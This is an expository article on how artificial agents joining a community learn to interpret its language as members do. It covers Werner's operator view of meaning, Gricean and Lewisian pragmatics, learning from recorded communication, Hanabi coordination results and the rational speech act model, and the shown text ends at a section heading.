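# How artificial agents joining a community learn to interpret its language as its members do

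## The problem: a learner who interprets messages differently from the group

Members of a language community share a vocabulary and also agree, mostly without having discussed it, on how to take a remark, such as whether "the door is open" is news, a complaint or a request to shut it. An outsider, such as a child, a new employee or a robot, may know every word and still not know this. How such an agent comes to interpret messages as the members do is partly a question for linguistics and the philosophy of language, and partly one for multi-agent systems research, the branch of computer science that studies several artificial agents acting in a common environment. The incoming agent is the learner (some papers write "joiner" or "newcomer"), and the agents already there, human or artificial, are the community. A learner usually starts with partial understanding, meaning that some of its interpretations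 match the community's and others do not.

Eric Werner, a theorist of multi-agent systems, formalized the problem. His fullest statement of it is *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), an essay adapted from a 1996 book chapter. The essay is mainly about what makes a society possible, and it gives language learning only a few paragraphs. But the notation he develops for other purposes can be used to state exactly what the learner has wrong.

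### Messages as operators

Werner asks how a sound as small as "mouse" can give a hearer so much information. He answers that the hearer already has most of it. On his account, to understand a symbol is to connect it with stored information and change one's picture of the world in response. He therefore treats the meaning of a message as an operator, a function that takes the hearer's mental state and returns a new one. When Dany hears and accepts that Sophie is in the kitchen, the message updates Dany's picture of the house to include Sophie in the kitchen.

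A language that changed only pictures of the world would not get a group very far. Cave dwellers who hear that a bear is coming can simply run, if they have the habit of running from bears. Killing a mammoth takes plans that fit together, and so, Werner argues, there must be messages that act on the hearer's intentions. He adds evaluations as a further component and writes the whole state of an agent A as

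R_A = (I_A, S_A, V_A)

Here I_A is A's information, which Werner models as the set of possible histories of the world that A has not ruled out, so the set shrinks as A learns more. In his example, Mary knows that Joe holds the queen of hearts but not whether his other card is the king of hearts or the jack of spades, so her set has two members. Once she learns that it is the king, the set has one. S_A is A's intentional state, the set of strategies that may be guiding A, where a strategy is a rule that assigns a choice to each state of information A might be in. If S_A contains only one strategy, all of A's choices are settled, and more are left open as the set grows. V_A is A's evaluations, which may be a utility function (a numerical score for objects and situations) or just a record of wants.

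The central equation is then

Prag_A(α)(R_A) = R′_A

Here α is a sentence in the language the agents use with one another. Prag_A(α) is the operator that A associates with that sentence, R_A is A's state before hearing it, and R′_A is A's state afterwards. The operator acts on all three components of the state (information, intentions and evaluations), though it may leave some unchanged. This is pragmatic interpretation in Werner's sense, the change a message makes to its hearer's state.

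Werner's 1988 conference paper *A Formal Computational Semantics and Pragmatics of Speech Acts* is more explicit about how the sets change. The assertion "Jon opened the door" reduces I to the histories in which Jon opened it. The command "Open the door" removes from S every plan that does not guarantee that the hearer opens the door.

This gives Werner a definition of force, the feature that separates "Open the door!" from "The door is open". The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who developed the theory of speech acts, held that such sentences may share a content and differ in force. Werner objects that Searle and his co-author Daniel Vanderveken did not explain force. They described a command as fitting the world to the words, which he thinks amounts to little more than observing that people use commands to change things. On his account, the force of a speech act is the part of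 the hearer's state that it mainly targets. "He is in the kitchen" targets I, "Please give me some more cable" targets S, and "I like that" targets V. A command also has a minor effect on I, since the hearer now knows that someone has given it.

All of this assumes that the hearer accepts the message. Werner describes how acceptance would change a competent hearer's state, and he sets aside any side effects the utterance has on a particular person. In the 1988 paper, each agent first works out a message's effect on hypothetical copies of its I and S, then either applies the result to its actual state or rejects it. A newcomer robot that understands an order but declines it has therefore interpreted the order correctly, because its hypothetical plans changed in the right way. A supervisor watching it may not be able to tell it from a robot that couldn't make sense of the words and learned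 only that someone spoke.

### Why each agent needs its own semantics

The logician Alfred Tarski distinguished the object language, the formal language a logician studies, from the metalanguage the logician uses to talk about it. Werner applies this distinction to agents and extends it. The designer of a multi-agent system observes it from outside and has a theory of what the agents' messages mean, which Werner calls a meta-semantics. Each agent also has its own interpretation, which is part of the agent and as local to it as its memory. Werner divides this interpretation into object semantics, which relates sentences to the world, and object pragmatics, which relates sentences to changes of state.

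Earlier formal theories of meaning had only the observer's version. Tarski's semantics, and the possible-world semantics that followed it, assign one interpretation to a language from a standpoint outside all its speakers. Werner's charge is that such theories tacitly credit every speaker with that one interpretation. If they were right to do so, no two speakers of a language could ever take a sentence differently. There would be no misunderstanding to explain, and nobody could begin with a wrong interpretation and improve on it. Attach the interpretation to the agent instead, and it becomes possible to write

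Prag_A(α) ≠ Prag_B(α)

for two agents who use the same sentence of the same language. Because an agent's operators belong to it in the way its beliefs do, they can also change over time, and learning a language can then mean that the learner's operators change until they match the community's. Werner contrasts this with the work of Noam Chomsky, who in his view dealt only with how speakers learn syntax.

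Werner observes that programmers often confuse the language they use to describe their agents with the language the agents use among themselves, usually without noticing, and he blames this habit for systems that are messy and hard to extend. The same habit could also hide a learner's errors, because a designer who has labelled a message in the program with what it is supposed to do will tend to assume that the agent receiving it will interpret it that way.

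The inequality covers every degree of difference. The extreme case is what Werner calls the alien agent, which evolved and was raised outside the multi-agent world in question and so lacks its members' ways of understanding things. Werner treats alienness as a matter of degree, and the learner with partial understanding is a mild case. Mild cases are in one respect worse, because the learner and the community agree on so many messages that nobody has a reason to look for the few they interpret differently.

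### A loose panel

Werner imagines robots building a space station and using a simplified language of commands, requests, reports and simple evaluations. Suppose a new robot, the learner, joins the fitters on this crew, and during assembly the supervisor says, "Panel four is loose." When the supervisor makes a remark like this during assembly, the established fitters take it as a job to do, but the learner takes it as a fact about the panel.

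This example keeps the sets small by starting every robot in the same state. None knows whether panel four is loose or tight. Each has three possible plans for the next hour: lay cable the whole time, lay cable and then fasten panel four, or fasten panel four and then lay cable. Each prefers the station to be sound, and the remark does not change that preference.

| | Before the message | Fitters afterwards | Learner afterwards |
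|---|---|---|---|
| I (information) | Panel four loose, or panel four tight | Panel four loose | Panel four loose |
| S (plans) | Cable only; cable then panel; panel then cable | Cable then panel; panel then cable | Cable only; cable then panel; panel then cable |
| V (evaluations) | A sound station is better | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With C for the crew's fitters and L for the learner, the two changes are

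Prag_C(α)(I, S, V) = (I′, S′, V)

Prag_L(α)(I, S, V) = (I′, S, V)

where I′ contains the histories in I in which panel four is loose, and S′ contains the strategies in S that guarantee that the robot fastens it. In ordinary terms the fitters have added "fasten panel four" to their plans. In Werner's notation, adding a task means striking out every plan that omits it. (All the robots also record that the supervisor has spoken. Werner usually leaves that step out of his formulas, and the table does the same.)

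The learner understands the words. If asked, it would correctly say which panel the supervisor meant and what is wrong with that panel. Its only error is in S. It may even fasten the panel, since two of the three plans it has not ruled out include this, which suggests that the right behaviour need not come from the right interpretation.

The supervisor is now also wrong about the learner's plans. In Werner's notation, one agent's state can represent another's, so the supervisor has a set of plans it believes the learner may be following. Werner counts such a belief as correct only if the set includes every plan the other agent really has open. After the remark, the supervisor's set contains only the two plans that include the panel, but the learner has three plans open. If the supervisor then sends the other fitters to the far end of the station, panel four may well stay loose, even though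 nobody has said anything false or disobeyed an order.

The example raises a difficulty for Werner's scheme. "Panel four is loose" appears to be an assertion, and his 1988 formula for assertions changes only I (information), not S (strategy), so the learner is the one following the formula. The theory can explain the fitters' behavior in two ways. Their operator for this sentence may act on S as well as I, which the general equation permits. Or it may act on I alone, and the fitters may already have had a standing plan to fasten anything loose. Since a strategy is a rule from information to choices, such a plan would send them to the panel as soon as they learned of it. In that case, learner and fitters interpret the sentence identically, but the learner lacks the standing plan. Watching a fitter that discovers a loose panel by itself would show which explanation is right. If it fastens the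 panel unprompted, it has the standing plan, but if it carries on until the supervisor mentions the panel, it is responding to the remark. The table assumes a crew that responds to the remark, where the supervisor hands out the work.

### The other meaning of "pragmatic"

Most linguists and philosophers use "pragmatic" in a sense that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice imagines two people talking about a friend who has taken a job in a bank. Asked how the friend is getting on, one of them replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker says only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but means something more, perhaps that he is the sort to give in to temptation. Grice's term for meaning one thing by saying another is "implicature". In his account, hearers work out what is meant by assuming that speakers generally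 cooperate, which involves giving about as much information as the purpose requires, trying to be truthful, staying relevant and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short of this, the hearer looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. In a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, she answers that she has to work, and Alan gathers that she is not going.

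For Grice, pragmatics concerns how a hearer gets from the words to what the speaker meant. Werner's operator is the whole change a message makes in the hearer, including the part that comes from its literal meaning. When the learner takes in that panel four is loose, it is therefore interpreting pragmatically in Werner's sense, though no implicature is involved.

The two senses both apply to the part of the change that the learner missed. A fitter might reason, as Grice describes, that the supervisor knows the fitter can fasten panels and would have no reason to mention this one unless it wanted the panel fastened. That conclusion takes S to S′. Grice remarked that he had framed his maxims as if talk served only to exchange information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover influencing and directing what other people do. Werner's S is a natural place to record such effects. Werner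 doesn't explain how a hearer arrives at his operator, and Gricean reasoning is one possible explanation.

Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, and hearers understand this without visible effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a convention of use, separate from the meaning of "some", and notes that new speakers pick up conventions from earlier ones, often without instruction. If the crew's use of "loose" is a convention of that kind, a learner that reasons flawlessly about cooperative speakers might still fail to infer it.

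### Convention, common ground and the reference game

The standard account of convention comes from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis. Even *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which argues that a single person can have conventions, describes it as arguably the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, situations in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and do not care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they do not. A convention is a regularity in behavior that solves a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. Lewis also requires that some other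 regularity would have worked as well, and that all of this is common knowledge in the group.

That last condition about alternatives makes the learner's position hard. A crew's lexicon, its mapping from words to what they literally apply to, is conventional, and the learner already has it. The crew's use of reports as requests may be conventional too. Another crew might treat "Panel four is loose" as an entry for the log and say "Fasten panel four" when it wants the work done. Either practice works as long as everyone on the crew follows it. So the learner can't tell from the sentence alone which practice its crew follows, and it needs evidence about this particular crew.

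Critics have challenged almost every clause of Lewis's definition. Margaret Gilbert holds that a convention also involves how people ought to behave. Tyler Burge holds that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative to it. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. If he is right, a community may struggle to explain its conventions to a newcomer, because it may never have occurred to the members that anyone could interpret their words differently.

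Conversation also depends on common ground, which is what the parties take themselves to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them. One influential model treats common ground as a set of possible worlds, which each assertion narrows, and the linguist Paul Portner added a "to-do list" to which commands add items. These closely resemble Werner's I and S, except that Werner's sets belong to one agent, whereas common ground, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts it, is a property of sets of individuals. After the supervisor's remark, the looseness of panel four is common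 ground between supervisor and learner, but the supervisor wrongly takes it to be common ground that the learner will now fasten it.

Much of the experimental work on interpretation uses a far simpler set-up, the reference game. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how AI systems use language in context, describes the usual form, in which a speaker and a listener see the same set of objects, the speaker describes one, and the listener has to pick it out. In a version called Colors in Context, the objects are three colour swatches, and even a phrase like "plain blue" can refer to different swatches depending on the other two. The game is easy to run and score, and it reveals a lot about how people narrow down what a speaker is referring to.

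A reference game would not reveal the problem with the learner on the space station, because the rules specify in advance that the listener will use its interpretation to pick an object. In Werner's terms, the game tests changes to I and holds S fixed. Given a row of panels and the words "the loose one", the learner will choose panel four every time. The building game that Fried and colleagues mention is closer to the learner's problem, because "four planks" may be a description or a command depending on what the speaker is trying to bring about.

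### What convergence would mean

If learning means that Prag_L comes to match Prag_C, then convergence is the shrinking of the difference between them over time. Werner offers no measure of that difference. A simple one, purely as an illustration, takes a list of messages and a list of situations in which a hearer might receive them, and counts the pairs on which learner and community make the same change of state:

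agreement at time t = (pairs for which Prag_L(α)(R) = Prag_C(α)(R) at time t) ÷ (all pairs)

Ten messages and four situations make 40 pairs. A learner that matches the community on 30 of them scores 0.75. If it later matches on 36, it scores 0.9, and the difference shrinks from 0.25 to 0.1.

The count has to cover situations as well as messages because the same words require different changes at different times. Suppose that the supervisor reads out the inspection log at the end of each shift, and that the fitters then merely take note of a loose panel. A learner that never treats "Panel four is loose" as a job matches the fitters at the log reading but fails during assembly. If it overcorrects and fetches its toolbox whenever anyone mentions a panel, it matches them only during assembly. It scores one half on this sentence in both cases, although the faults are opposite. The score can therefore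 show that a learner is making mistakes, but not what it should change. It also gives a rare, harmless mistake the same weight as one that leaves a hole in the hull.

A deeper problem is that the measure needs a Prag_C for the whole community, but Werner gives each agent its own operator. One could define Prag_C as the change that most members make, but the learner would then have nothing to match where members are evenly split. Werner also lets the operator depend on the hearer's role, so a fitter should be compared with other fitters, not with a supervisor who hears the same words. The definition also compares states that nobody can observe directly in human members, though a designer may be able to inspect them in artificial members if the design keeps information and plans separate.

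Werner specifies what has to change in the learner and what it has to change towards, but he says very little about how the learner gets from its starting operators to the community's. He requires a theory of language learning to explain how the learner's object pragmatics comes into line with the community's, and he attributes the change to communicative interaction between the agent and its social context. He gives no learning algorithm, which would take the learner's current operators and an exchange it has just been part of and return revised operators. The 1988 paper leaves even the algorithm for interpretation itself, which would compute Prag, to later and more detailed design work.

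Other researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. A learner might watch members talk and record what they do next, or infer what a speaker meant from an utterance. It might learn which habits belong to one partner and which to the whole group. It might pick up the community's interpretations by joining in the work, by having members correct it, or by finding out which of its responses they criticize. These proposals differ on how much successful coordination proves and whether the learner should do all the adapting.

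## Learning by watching the community communicate

A robot that learns by trial and error on a working crew disrupts the crew's work with its errors. Each time it treats "Panel four is loose" as information rather than a request to tighten the panel, the panel stays loose. The supervisor may then start spelling out every job, which changes the practice the robot was supposed to learn. The robot can avoid both problems by studying recordings of the crew at work and forming its interpretations from those before it joins.

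*Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) formalizes learning by watching a community communicate as the Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem. Cope and McBurney concede that an agent free to interact with the community could use ordinary reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating the ones that earn reward. But they focus on teams for which this would be too disruptive, so their newcomer, the "joiner", has to perform well the first time it takes part.

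Self-play cannot replace recordings of the community communicating. Artificial agents can develop a code together through self-play, but the meaning of each symbol is arbitrary. A second training run will very probably produce a different code, so agents from the two runs will not understand each other.

### Strangers with and without records

In much of the research on artificial teammates, the newcomer gets no records of the community's communication. In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained independently must cooperate the first time they meet. Their designers may agree on a general rule for training them, but not on what any signal means.

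*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. They would earn 10 every time if they both took "light on" to mean cat, or both took it to mean dog, but strangers can't know which meaning the other will choose, so their best plan is to remove the wall and earn 5. Several of the language models in the study risked using the light instead. In one game Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat because it thought this was the usual meaning, but GPT-5.2 guessed dog, which it had called the natural meaning. A single recorded round between two established players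 would have shown a newcomer which meaning they used, raising its safe payoff from 5 to 10.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues distinguish zero-shot coordination, which pairs agents trained by the same algorithm, from the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, which allows any kind of teammate. Most work on ad hoc teamwork also assumes as little as possible about the teammates, though some researchers have given the agent the team's code in advance. Cope and McBurney think that assuming nothing often makes the problem harder than it needs to be. For example, when someone is hurt on a London street, passers-by who have never met organize help by speaking English. Unlike these passers-by, the joining agent does not know the community's language, but it has a record of members using it.

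### What the joiner sees and what it has to do

Each row of the record has four entries:

(o_s, m, o_r, a_r)

Here o_s is what the speaker observed, m is the message it sent, o_r is what the listener observed, and a_r is the action the listener took. On the space station, a row might contain the supervisor's view of a loose panel, the words "Panel four is loose", a fitter's view of its cable, and the fitter's move towards the panel. The row does not include Werner's mental states, so the joiner has to work from each agent's inputs and outputs.

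Because each row includes o_r, an agent can in principle learn from the record to distinguish a remark made during assembly from the same words at the log reading, provided that fitters can observe which is happening. The agent cannot learn whether the fitters are responding to the remark or following a standing plan, because every row contains a message and the agent would need to see what fitters do when nobody has spoken.

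In the version of the problem that Cope and McBurney study, the joiner replaces one member, k, and the others carry on as before. The task is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing messages and actions, such that

π_J ∈ argmax_π′ Reward({π′} ∪ Π₋k)

where Π₋k is the community without k and Reward is the total that the team can expect to earn. In words, the joiner should be whichever replacement lets the team earn most. This asks only for results, and an agent that got them by interpreting messages in some way of its own would satisfy the formula completely.

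Cope and McBurney then split the policy into a communication policy, which turns observations into messages, and an environment policy, which turns observations and incoming messages into actions. A joiner can learn to steer a car without the community, because steering works the same way whatever the passengers call "left", but it can learn the community's code only from the record of its members communicating.

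To find out how much a team depends on its code, they block the messages and see whether the reward falls. A fall is good evidence only if the agents were really communicating, and for this they rely on two conditions from the computer scientist Ryan Lowe and colleagues. Cope and McBurney (2022), in *Joining the Conversation*, give the formal versions. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if there is at least one message m for which

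d(π(τ | z, 0), π(τ | z, m)) > 0

where τ is a course of action, z is whatever else the listener has to go on, 0 is a blank message, and d measures how far apart the two resulting patterns of action are. Some message, in other words, must lead the listener to act differently from how it would have acted on hearing nothing.

Both conditions are weak. A fitter that drops its tools whenever anyone speaks meets the test for positive listening, even if it understands nothing. The test also measures only actions, so a learner that understands that panel four is loose but goes on laying cable as before does not pass.

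### Copying and translating

Cope and McBurney compare two ways of using the record. The simpler one is behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to reproduce recorded choices. They divide the rows into those where member k was speaking and those where it was listening. A neural network learns to predict k's message from k's observation in the speaking rows, and k's action from k's observation and the message k received in the listening rows. Training penalizes the network for giving a low probability to what k did. The joiner never practises the task, and it will copy any pointless habits along with the useful ones.

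Their own method has the joiner practise first and translate afterwards:

1. The designers build a practice team in the same environment, with a counterpart for every member of the real community. It trains by self-play and develops a code of its own.
2. For each recorded observation by k as speaker, the joiner computes what it would have said in its own code. A signalling translator learns to turn that message into the one k really sent.
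3. For each message that k received, the joiner computes what its practice partner would have said on seeing what the real speaker saw. A listening translator learns to turn the community's message into that one.
4. On the job, the joiner translates incoming messages into its own code and acts on them as it learned to in practice. It composes its replies in its own code and translates them before sending.

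Suppose that the crew communicates in syllables and that the joiner's practice team settled on numbers.

| What the speaker saw | What the crew's speaker sent | What the practice partner would have sent | What the joiner learned to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loose panel | ka | 3 | Fasten the panel |
| A short cable | mo | 1 | Fetch more cable |
| A dead lamp | ti | 2 | Replace the lamp |

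The middle two columns are the joiner's dictionary. When it hears "mo", it finds the matching number, 1, and fetches cable. When it sees a dead lamp, it thinks of 2, finds the matching word, "ti", and sends it. Three rows of the record, one for each situation, are enough to fill in the table. A clone with the same three rows would know only how a fitter moved on hearing "ka" from the one spot where the fitter was standing.

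The translators also take the agent's current observation as an input, because the symbols in two codes may not match one for one. If the practice team used 3 for both loose panels and dead lamps, the joiner can still choose between "ka" and "ti" when it speaks, because it can see which one is in front of it. When it listens, it will translate both syllables as 3 and respond to both the same way unless it can tell the situations apart from its own observation.

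A less obvious weakness is that the last column of the table comes entirely from practice. The listening translator learns what the speaker saw when it said "ka", but its training doesn't use what the recorded listener did next. If this crew leaves loose panels for the night shift, a clone will learn to leave them too, while the translator will fasten them because that worked in practice. In Werner's terms, translation recovers what a message conveys about the world (I), but takes the message's effect on plans (S) from the joiner's own experience. Translation may or may not correct the error of the loose-panel learner, which was only in S.

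### The grid and the driving game

Cope and McBurney first tested both methods on teams of three agents moving around a five-by-five grid. Each agent had to reach a goal square it could see only from one square away, but it always knew roughly where a teammate's goal was. At each step, the team lost a point for every agent not yet at its goal. The task required both kinds of skill, and blocking messages hurt these teams about as much as hiding shared observations from the part of the agent that chooses actions.

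With records of 100 episodes, cloned joiners and translating joiners both did as well as the member they replaced. Agents and goals had started on random squares, so the records contained examples of what to do from all over the grid. The experimenters then kept only the entries in which the member to be replaced was in the grid's first two columns. Translators did as well as before, but clones did significantly worse.

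In the driving game, each of two agents steered through open space to one of eight goals, and only its partner knew which one. The experimenters varied the record from 10 to 1,000 episodes. Translators did well even with very small records and started notably ahead of clones, but clones overtook them as the record grew. The experimenters then put a pit in the middle of the map, with a heavy penalty for entering it. This made little difference to translators, but clones lost a large part of their reward, even with 1,000 episodes, where they had previously beaten translators.

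The pit has this effect because competent drivers avoid it, so their records contain almost no examples of a car in or near it. A clone that drifts there has almost nothing to copy, makes another mistake, and ends up somewhere even less familiar. More episodes from the same drivers do not help, because they avoid the pit in those too. A translator has driven into the pit many times in practice and has learned how to get out. With no pit and plenty of data, a clone rarely encounters anything new, and it can learn details of how this particular team drives. A translator keeps its own driving style and the distinctions its own code makes, which probably explains why extra records eventually help it less.

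Earlier work points to the same weakness in cloning. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) used a game in which a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to. With 20 symbols available and one symbol per landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Cloning produced a good speaker, which only has to learn a table with three entries. It failed badly for listeners, which also have to move, and their trouble was mostly in acting on the code rather than learning it. With fewer than 1,024 observations, their scores are too low to appear on the paper's chart.

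Lerer and Peysakhovich combined practice and observation differently, by adding a penalty during self-play for departing from the recorded choices. In a simulated town where separate training runs settled on driving either on the left or on the right, two observations of each of ten drivers were enough to lead training to the local rule. Their method can also reach conventions that practice alone does not find. In a hunting game, two agents score highest by catching a stag together, but no run of self-play alone discovered this, because an agent that hunts the stag by itself gets no reward. With recorded examples of joint hunting, self-play often did. The failure of practice alone is a problem for translation learning, which can only translate the community's messages into ones the practice team already uses. A joiner whose team never learned to hunt stags together would have no message of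 its own to match "meet me at the stag".

Cope and McBurney also tried their methods on data from one person, who drove both cars at once with two sets of keys for 70 episodes and could see both goals. The user sent no messages, so the experimenters created them afterwards by treating each car's movement as an instruction from the other car. They then doubled the data to 140 episodes by swapping the cars' roles. In the test, a player drove towards a hidden goal on instructions such as "Accelerate", without knowing whether they came from a translator, a clone or a random generator. The translator's instructions helped, but the clone's were no better than random ones. The players seem to have been Cope and McBurney themselves, who describe the games as ones "we played". The result supports translation when records are few, but it does not show an agent learning a language that people speak.

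The artificial communities were easy in other ways too. Their two or three members shared one trained network, so the joiner never had to choose which member to match when members disagreed. The records were complete and free of errors. The joiner did all its learning before the first meeting, so its score there measures how close it got by watching, but not how the remaining difference might shrink once it is working with the members.

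### Confused speakers and missing observations

A record of real speakers will include some bad instructions. Cope and McBurney model this in a 2022 workshop paper, without experiments. In their example, one person with a shopping list and a map of the supermarket writes a note for a second person, who fetches the items. An observer sees the notes and the routes that shoppers took. The observer can learn to write its own notes by learning which notes go with which routes. Understanding other people's notes is harder, because the observer never sees the route the writer had in mind. If it assumes that writers are perfect, it has to conclude that a shopper who walked into a dead end was meant to go there.

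The model assumes instead that writers tend to intend good routes and tend to choose notes that produce something close to them. The observer's best guess at the intended route is then the τ that maximizes

V(τ) − α·d(τ, τ_i)

where V(τ) is how good a route is, τ_i is the route the shopper actually took, d is the distance between the two, and α sets how far the observer trusts writers to get their meaning across. Say that the shopper's route was worth 4 and that a similar route, at distance 2, was worth 9. With α = 1 the better route scores 9 − 2 = 7 against 4, and the observer concludes that the note was confusing. With α = 3 it scores 9 − 6 = 3, and the observer takes the shopper's route to be what the writer meant.

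What the observer learns depends on α, but the right value can't be determined from the record. An observer that gives writers too little credit for clarity will mistake real conventions for poor writing. For example, if a store's staff always take the long way round to keep the front aisle clear, and V leaves out that reason, such an observer will attribute the detour to badly written notes.

Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, drop a different assumption, that the learner can see what the speaker and listener saw. In their grid game, the speaker knows where the goal is, the listener walks to it, and the learner gets only the message and the listener's moves. Suppose the grid is four squares by four, and the listener hears 0011 and goes right, right and up. A sensible listener would not walk into a wall or away from the goal, so the goal must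 be in the two right-hand columns and the top three rows. That leaves six of the 16 squares, and further walks after the same message narrow the possibilities.

A network trained to make this kind of inference on a five-by-five grid identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, came within one square on another 12, and missed the last by two squares. The test was favourable because the walks came from the same policy that the network used as its standard for a sensible walk. A community that took different but equally good routes would be harder to decode.

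### Records of a human community

Better evidence about human conventions comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give one another only a limited number of hints. The top score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to 0. Players on the website hanab.live share a set of conventions about what hints mean, called the H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 of their two-player games and used them to build artificial stand-ins for human players. They released only 1,858 of the games for other researchers to learn from.

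An agent cloned from the small release averaged 2.12 points with the stand-ins. Agents cloned from the full collection averaged about 19 to 19.5, though their partners were copies of themselves. They still scored 0 in 11% to 18% of games. Further self-play, with a penalty for departing from human-like play, raised the averages to around 23 and nearly eliminated scores of 0. So here too, cloning improves greatly with more data, and practice again corrects many of its errors.

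In the same tests, a method that used no human games outscored the best method using the small release, which counts against observation. Off-Belief Learning, a zero-shot method that restricts how an agent may interpret its partner's past moves, averaged 21.04 with the stand-ins, compared with 19.41. But the stand-ins, like people, take account of unexpected moves, so they may have partly adapted to the agents. Off-Belief agents scored much lower with a stricter partner. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired them with a bot that Hanabi players had built to follow the basic H-group conventions, and the best of these agents averaged 5.56.

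*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports games in which two agents trained with the help of human records played with human strangers. Overall, the agents did better than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience who also played with strangers. But when the partner was another expert, the human experts did clearly better than the agents. There were few games in each group, but the pattern is what one would expect if experts share conventions that the agents had only partly learned.

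Chirra and colleagues gave their own agents the conventions in writing instead of in recorded games. The agents were language models that wrote a Hanabi-playing program, tested it against itself and revised it for up to two hours. Without the written rules, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points when paired with the convention-following bot. With the rules, they averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. The models could already recall much of the H-group system from their original training, which is also a form of learning by watching.

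With bots trained on human games, programs written by two of the four models scored slightly lower with the written rules than without them. Hanabi players mix and adapt their conventions during a game, which the basic rules leave out. The best results with both kinds of bot came from neural networks that practised by self-play while partly imitating one of the rule-following programs. These networks averaged between 21 and 22 points, and that stage of their training used no recorded games. A newcomer may therefore be able to replace much of the watching with reading and practice, but only if the members have noticed their conventions and written them down.

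## Learning by inferring what speakers mean

Recordings of a crew at work show which words its members used in which situations, but not which other words they could have used. Many linguists and cognitive scientists think a learner should consider these alternatives too, by asking why the speaker chose one expression over another.

Frank and Goodman (2014), in *Inferring word meanings by assuming that speakers are informative*, give the example of two toy dinosaurs. Both wear a bandanna, and one also wears a headband. Someone points to the one wearing both and calls it "a dinosaur with a dax". This would be true whether "dax" meant headband or bandanna, but only a word for headband would distinguish this dinosaur from the other, so "dax" probably means headband. *PragReST* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to reason this way, states the general principle: if the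 speaker had meant one thing, they would probably have used a different expression, so they probably meant something else.

Frank and Goodman calculate the strength of this inference by assuming that speakers favour words that fit few of the objects in view. The headband is on one dinosaur and the bandanna is on two, so the probability that "dax" means headband is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. They then showed 201 adults pictures of three objects and asked them to split a $100 bet between two possible meanings of a foreign word. When one feature was unique to the target and two objects had the other, the model predicted an average bet of $66.70 on the unique feature, and the actual average was $66.80. When all three objects had the second feature, the model predicted $75 and the average was $70.30.

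Children aged three to five chose the rarer feature between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on their age and on how the experimenter introduced the word. To check whether they had simply found the headband more eye-catching, the experimenter taught some children one new word and then asked them about a different one. These children mostly chose the other feature, so they had attached the first word to the rarer feature. Children who heard no new word chose at chance.

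### The rational speech act equations

Frank and Goodman's model belongs to the rational speech act framework, which they introduced in 2012. It begins with an imaginary literal listener, who knows what the words apply to and gives no thought to the speaker. The speaker chooses words with this listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

Literal(o | w, M) ∝ M(w, o) × P(o)

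Speaker(w | o, M) ∝ exp(λ × [log Literal(o | w, M) − cost(w)])

Pragmatic(o | w, M) ∝ Speaker(w | o, M) × P(o)

Here w is a word and o is an object that the speaker might mean. M is the lexicon, and M(w, o) is 1 if the word applies to the object and 0 if it does not (some versions allow values in between). P(o) is the probability, before anyone speaks, that the object will come up, and cost(w) is the effort of saying the word. λ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word. At 0 the choice is random, and at high values the speaker almost always picks the best. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each option is its right-hand side divided by the total for all options.

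*Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018) uses an example with two colour swatches, where "blue" is true of both and "cyan" only of the left one. Suppose both swatches are equally likely, the model applies no penalty for using either word, and λ is 1. The speaker's score for a word then equals the literal listener's probability.

1. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each swatch 1/2. One who hears "cyan" gives the left swatch 1.
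2. For the left swatch, the speaker's scores are 1/2 for "blue" and 1 for "cyan", so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/3 and "cyan" with probability 2/3. For the right swatch, the speaker can only say "blue".
3. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares 1/3 for the left swatch with 1 for the right. Dividing by the total gives 1/4 and 3/4.

The pragmatic listener therefore takes "blue" to mean the right swatch, although the word is equally true of both. A speaker can then plan for the pragmatic listener, a listener can expect that, and so on. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations, every extra round of this reasoning made communication more accurate, though most of the gain came in the first few. But their speaker and listener started with the same lexicon, which they name as a limitation. A newcomer to a community can't assume that it shares everyone else's lexicon.

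### Why a perfectly adaptable speaker teaches nothing

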